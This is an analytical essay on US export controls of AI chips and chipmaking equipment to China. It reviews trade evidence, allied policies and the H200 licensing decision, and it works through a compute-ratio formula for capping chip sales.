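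*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the broadest study of trade. The researchers collected monthly export figures from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies for 32 types of product in the chip supply chain, from January 2017 to August 2024. To find the effect of each round of American controls between 2020 and 2023, they compared exports of the restricted products to China with exports of other products and exports to other countries. This method removes changes that would have affected both groups, such as a worldwide chip shortage.

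They found that the controls cut US chip exports to China by 21 percent but had no statistically significant effect on US exports of chipmaking equipment. Equipment exports from other countries to China rose by 66 percent on average, or about $11.45 billion compared with the annual average before the controls. The European Union's rose by 139 percent and Japan's by 65 percent. Taiwan was the exception, with lower exports of both chips and equipment.

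The 21 percent figure is weak evidence about Nvidia, whose chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan and needn't pass through American customs on their way to China. The product categories are also too broad to distinguish AI chips from many ordinary ones. A Chinese factory making chips for cars could lawfully buy most of the equipment it wanted, so the increase in European and Japanese exports doesn't mean those countries were selling China the machines Washington wanted to keep from it. Some of the increase was probably stockpiling by buyers who expected tighter rules.

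Even so, the equipment result is hard to reconcile with claims that the controls have badly damaged American toolmakers. Applied Materials, the largest of them, reported that its sales to China rose from about $7 billion in its 2022 financial year to about $10 billion in 2024. SemiAnalysis called the industry's complaints "far overblown" and estimated that Huawei's network of factories would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, more than half of it American. American toolmakers could still have sold more without the controls, and they may have lost market share to Japanese and European competitors as the market grew.

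There is some evidence of harm at other companies. Bonnet and colleagues cite work by Crosignani and others (2026), which found that American suppliers lost profits, market value and jobs after Washington restricted their Chinese customers. Seth (2026) reports in *US firms pay price for Trump’s China tariffs, export controls, study finds* that the US-China Business Council's 2026 survey also points to lost sales. But the survey asked about tariffs as well as export controls, and the council represents companies that do business with China.

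### The allies

Phillips-Robins objects to selling the H200 to China partly because of how Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan would react. The United States spent years pressing them to restrict their own sales to China, telling them that the restrictions were vital to everyone's security. Complying hurt their companies and their relations with Beijing. If the United States now decides that selling advanced chips to China is in its interest, he argues, those governments will ask why they should continue to comply.

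He thinks this matters most for equipment. If the administration wants Nvidia to take customers from Chinese chipmakers, he writes, it should also make it harder for those chipmakers to buy machines. He endorses the House China Select Committee's recommendation to bar all sales of immersion lithography machines to China. The ban would need Dutch agreement, and he expects the Dutch to be skeptical of an American government with an inconsistent China policy.

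The Joint Research Centre found that Japanese and Dutch companies' sales to China kept growing after both countries introduced their own equipment controls in 2023. Phillips-Robins is therefore asking a lot, since a full ban would make ASML give up a business that had grown while American rules held back some of its competitors.

Allied governments took a few more steps before the H200 decision. The Netherlands extended its controls to more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025, and Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list that June. After the decision, progress seems to have stopped. Feith said in June 2026 that the administration's talks with allies had not yet produced results and that Japanese and Dutch suppliers were still selling China tools, parts and servicing. Phillips-Robins predicted this, but it's weak evidence that he has the cause right, because the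 Dutch and Japanese had strong commercial reasons to resist before Washington agreed to H200 sales.

Members of Congress have proposed applying more pressure. The April 2026 text of a bill called the MATCH Act would require officials to identify the most important chipmaking equipment within 90 days and again each year for five years (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Feith says the bill would push Japan and the Netherlands to match American controls. If they refused, Washington could use its legal authority over foreign products that rely on American technology.

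That authority makes allied consent less necessary than Phillips-Robins suggests. The United States used it in 2020 to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips, and McGuire says Huawei then produced no AI chips until 2024. But TSMC's dies still reached Huawei illegally, and an ally that resents the rules has less reason to look for illegal shipments.

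## How many chips to sell to China

In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 came out in March 2024 and belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, as does the H100. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation is more powerful, but many of the world's largest AI clusters still run on Hopper chips.

The Commerce Department turned the decision into a formal rule in January 2026, which lets China buy at most half as many H200s as Nvidia sells to American customers. BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* lists the other conditions. An outside laboratory must test the chips before export, Nvidia must certify that American buyers have enough, and Chinese buyers must show adequate security and may not use the chips for military purposes. Jon Finer, a deputy national security advisor under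 Biden, objected that the rule relies on Chinese buyers to tell the truth about their customers.

### Phillips-Robins's first response

Many China specialists were alarmed. Jake Sullivan called the decision "nuts", and Chris McGuire called it "a transformational moment for U.S. technology policy". Phillips-Robins replied the same week that they were worrying too early, because Trump had not yet decided how many chips to sell. He thought the number of chips mattered far more than which model was sold. Several million H200s could upend the AI race. A couple of hundred thousand would help the companies that bought them, but many would only replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled in or rented abroad.

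He took his main figure from the Institute for Progress. It estimated that without restrictions China would buy more than two million of the chips in a year, which would cut the US lead in installed compute from more than 10 times to between 1.2 and 5 times.

The upper end of that range is easy to reproduce. If China's existing chips were worth about two million H200s, another two million would double its compute and cut a ten-to-one lead to five to one. To cut the lead to 1.2 to one, China would need more than eight times the compute it started with. Two million H200s could achieve that only if all of China's existing chips were worth about 270,000 H200s. CSIS projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, so the average one would have to be about a seventeenth as powerful as an H200. The low figure is therefore probably based on far more than two million chips,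 or on a comparison narrower than the two national totals. Five to one is the safer estimate, though still a large drop from ten to one.

Phillips-Robins expected Washington to release the chips slowly, since it had kept the license requirement. Commerce could hold back each approval until Beijing made progress on something else, such as rare earth shipments. As a precedent, he pointed to the Persian Gulf, where Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates partnerships involving millions of Nvidia chips in May 2025. The first approvals took six months and covered 35,000 chips, reportedly because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the Emiratis to deliver their promised investments and because officials had security concerns.

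In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) had already tried to say how many chips should cause concern. They judged tens of thousands of chips over two or three years to be a manageable risk, but more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Gulf companies on track to build data centers nearly as large as the world's largest. They also pointed out that AI chips last only three to five years, so a buyer who breaks the terms risks losing the next license.

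### A limit set by the compute ratio

By April 2026 the 50 percent cap was in force, and Phillips-Robins and Tan thought it could still allow as many as two million sales. In their essay, they take "a pro-export framework as a given" because the administration seemed committed to one, and ask how the government can sell chips to China without losing its lead. They do not argue that selling is the best policy.

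They propose limiting both the quality and the number of chips sold to China. Exported chips should be no better than the best that China makes in commercially relevant quantities. Prototypes don't count, so a Chinese company can't raise the limit by building a handful of impressive chips. Washington should also cap the number sold so that the United States keeps about 8 or 9 times as much compute as China, slightly below the 9 to 12 times they estimated it had.

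If *U* is US compute, *C* is Chinese compute and *R* is the target ratio, then the amount Washington can allow is

permitted sales = *U*/*R* − *C*

For example, if *U* is 100, *C* is 10 and *R* is 8, China may have 12.5 units in total, so it can buy 2.5. If China's present stock is equivalent to two million H200s, those 2.5 units are equivalent to 500,000 H200s.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China Select Committee, has proposed a stricter version. As Phillips-Robins and Tan describe it, officials would allow exports only while total US data-center compute was at least 10 times China's. The table applies the same formula to all three targets, again with US compute set at 100.

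| True ratio before sales | Chinese compute | Permitted at 8 to 1 | Permitted at 9 to 1 | Permitted at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 1 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 to 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 9 to 1 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |

The true ratio could be any value in the first column, so nobody knows whether Moolenaar's rule would have allowed any sales in April 2026. The looser target leaves less uncertainty, but the amount it permits still triples from the bottom row to the top.

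The permitted amount is so uncertain because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose officials believe that *C* is 10 when it is really 12. They would allow 2.5 units, five times the 0.5 they should allow. China would end up with 14.5, and the American lead would fall to 6.9 to 1.

This is why Phillips-Robins and Tan dislike Moolenaar's suggestion that the intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. They say the agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial research, and that a wrong estimate would apply to a whole year of orders. They want officials to use industry sources as well.

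Some error is unavoidable, so Phillips-Robins and Tan advise officials to decide which mistake would be worse. Officials more worried about underestimating China should choose a cautious ratio, and those more worried about blocking harmless sales by American companies should allow more chips. Phillips-Robins and Tan don't say which mistake they think is worse, but their own argument favors caution. If officials allow too few chips, they can approve more next quarter, but they can't take back chips already sold.

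### Where the proposal runs into trouble

The limit on quality would seem to rule out the H200, though Phillips-Robins and Tan never say so outright. By their figures, the H200 has 50 percent more memory bandwidth and about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C. Until Huawei catches up, Nvidia would have to sell China a weaker chip.

How much the quality limit adds is also unclear. If Washington caps total compute, 1,000 H200s count the same as 1,320 chips with the processing power of a 910C. Fewer, stronger chips do work better in a cluster, and a quality limit would be a useful safeguard if officials got the cap wrong. But the limit matters less than the cap, as Phillips-Robins's December essay would suggest.

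Their comparison with the January rule is also imprecise. They call the 50 percent cap a 2-to-1 ratio and say it is probably too generous compared with 8 or 9 to 1. But the cap covers sales of one product, while their ratio covers every AI chip in each country. American companies also buy Blackwell chips and Google's processors, so China could buy all the H200s the cap allows and still have far less than half of America's compute. The cap is generous because it could let China buy two million chips, which might double its stock.

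Deciding what to count as Chinese compute is a harder problem. Phillips-Robins and Tan count a country's stock of chips. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It projects that under a transactional policy toward China, the American lead would peak at 7 to 1 in 2027, so a target of 8 to 1 would permit no sales. The same rule could therefore allow hundreds of thousands of chips or none, depending on whether officials include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

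The formula also works against the administration's reason for selling. Every chip Huawei makes raises *C*, which lowers the number Nvidia may sell unless American compute grows fast enough to make up for it. Nvidia would have to give up sales just as Huawei became a stronger competitor.

Finally, a ratio does little to prevent military uses that need only a modest number of chips. Matt Pottinger, a senior Asia advisor in Trump's first term, told Congress that H200s would help China with nuclear weapons, cyber warfare and autonomous drones. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had accepted in their Gulf essay that tens of thousands of chips are enough for nuclear weapons modeling, but thought it impractical to restrict chips at that level because so many people can rent that much computing power.

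### The arguments for selling none and for selling more

Opponents of any sales say the United States would be helping its main competitor. Sullivan complained that "we are literally handing away our advantage". Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official, thought chips could be decisive because China already has the engineers and the electricity. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) reports that 100 of 103 Chinese AI models examined were trained on American hardware. A Chinese company can use an Nvidia chip to build a model that competes with OpenAI's, and Nvidia's revenue does not help OpenAI.

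The chip shortage of 2026 strengthened this case. TSMC could not build factories fast enough to meet demand, and *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that an H200 uses the same scarce wafers, memory and packaging as newer chips. When regulatory uncertainty stalled H200 sales to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved production capacity to its next-generation Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and others had already ordered. This is good evidence that H200 sales to China directly reduce the supply of newer chips. The January rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China leave American buyers no worse off, and CNAS doubts that any exporter could do so honestly.

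Phillips-Robins's essays on China do not discuss the shortage, but it is easy to add to his formula. If every chip sold to China is one fewer for the United States, *U* falls as *C* rises and the permitted amount becomes

(*U* − *RC*)/(*R* + 1)

In the illustrative case that is 20/9, or about 2.2 instead of 2.5, so the shortage changes the cap very little. The shortage matters more to whether to sell at all, a question he sets aside, because an American company could have used each of those chips.

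Phillips-Robins responds to people who oppose selling China any chips mostly by arguing that a limited number would do limited harm. Though this is a reason not to panic, he doesn't use it to argue for sales. He also agrees with these opponents on several points, including that Trump got nothing from China in return.

Nvidia and the White House are the main advocates of freer sales. David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, said that selling advanced chips discourages Huawei and others from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Phillips-Robins and Tan reply that essentially unlimited sales of increasingly advanced chips would be "a surefire way to erase" one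 of America's main advantages. They hope that capped sales would still keep some Chinese developers using American technology.

Capped sales might keep some Chinese customers from Huawei, but because China is short of chips, a cap low enough to protect the American lead is also too low to take most of them. Beijing can limit the effect further. Perry World House reports that Beijing has told data-center operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers and has told AI labs to run their models on Chinese chips.

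Renting out chips through the cloud is a possible compromise, and AI Frontiers prefers it to selling them. An American cloud company can check what its customers are doing and cut them off at once. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also leaned toward renting in 2025. They wanted to stop Chinese customers from remotely training advanced models on exported chips, but saw benefits in keeping them dependent on foreign cloud services.

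### What China received

The US government approved the sale of far more chips to China than the couple of hundred thousand that Phillips-Robins had considered fairly safe. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's was 75,000. Both companies are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

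If all of those chips were as good as H200s and China's stock was equivalent to two million H200s, delivering them would have raised Chinese compute by 44 percent. With US compute unchanged, a 10-to-1 US lead would have fallen to about 7 to 1, below Phillips-Robins's target.

Few of the chips arrived, mainly because Beijing held them up. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as still negligible in July. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first chips went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licenses that China granted case by case. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips under its American license, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

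AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, says that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each by November, and that about 600,000 more were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. Even at $20,000 a chip, 600,000 chips would cost $12 billion, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales or the 600,000 figure is too high. If the figure is right, Beijing could raise China's compute substantially by letting in chips that Washington has already licensed.

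Phillips-Robins correctly predicted that few chips would be sold and that there would be difficulties on the Chinese side. But he expected Washington to control how many were sold and use that control as leverage. Threatening to withhold H200s gave Washington much less leverage over Beijing, which was willing to leave its own companies short, than it had over the Gulf governments, which wanted American chips badly enough to make concessions.

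On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no plans to resume. She did not explain why. Huang had resigned the week before, after leaks about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Nvidia reinstated him on November 23. The halt may not last, because he has long favored selling to China.

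The scandal also helped the members of Congress who wanted tighter controls. Since the summer, they had been trying to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill. Beijing denounced the chip bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over AI chip exports, the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling, and the MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. On December 3, the bills' supporters got the last approval they needed from lawmakers when Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

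Congress had not passed the defense bill as of December 5, 2026. If it does, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Phillips-Robins considers this kind of limit, based on the quality of each chip, less important. H200 sales would stay legal with a license, and the Commerce Department would still decide how many to approve.
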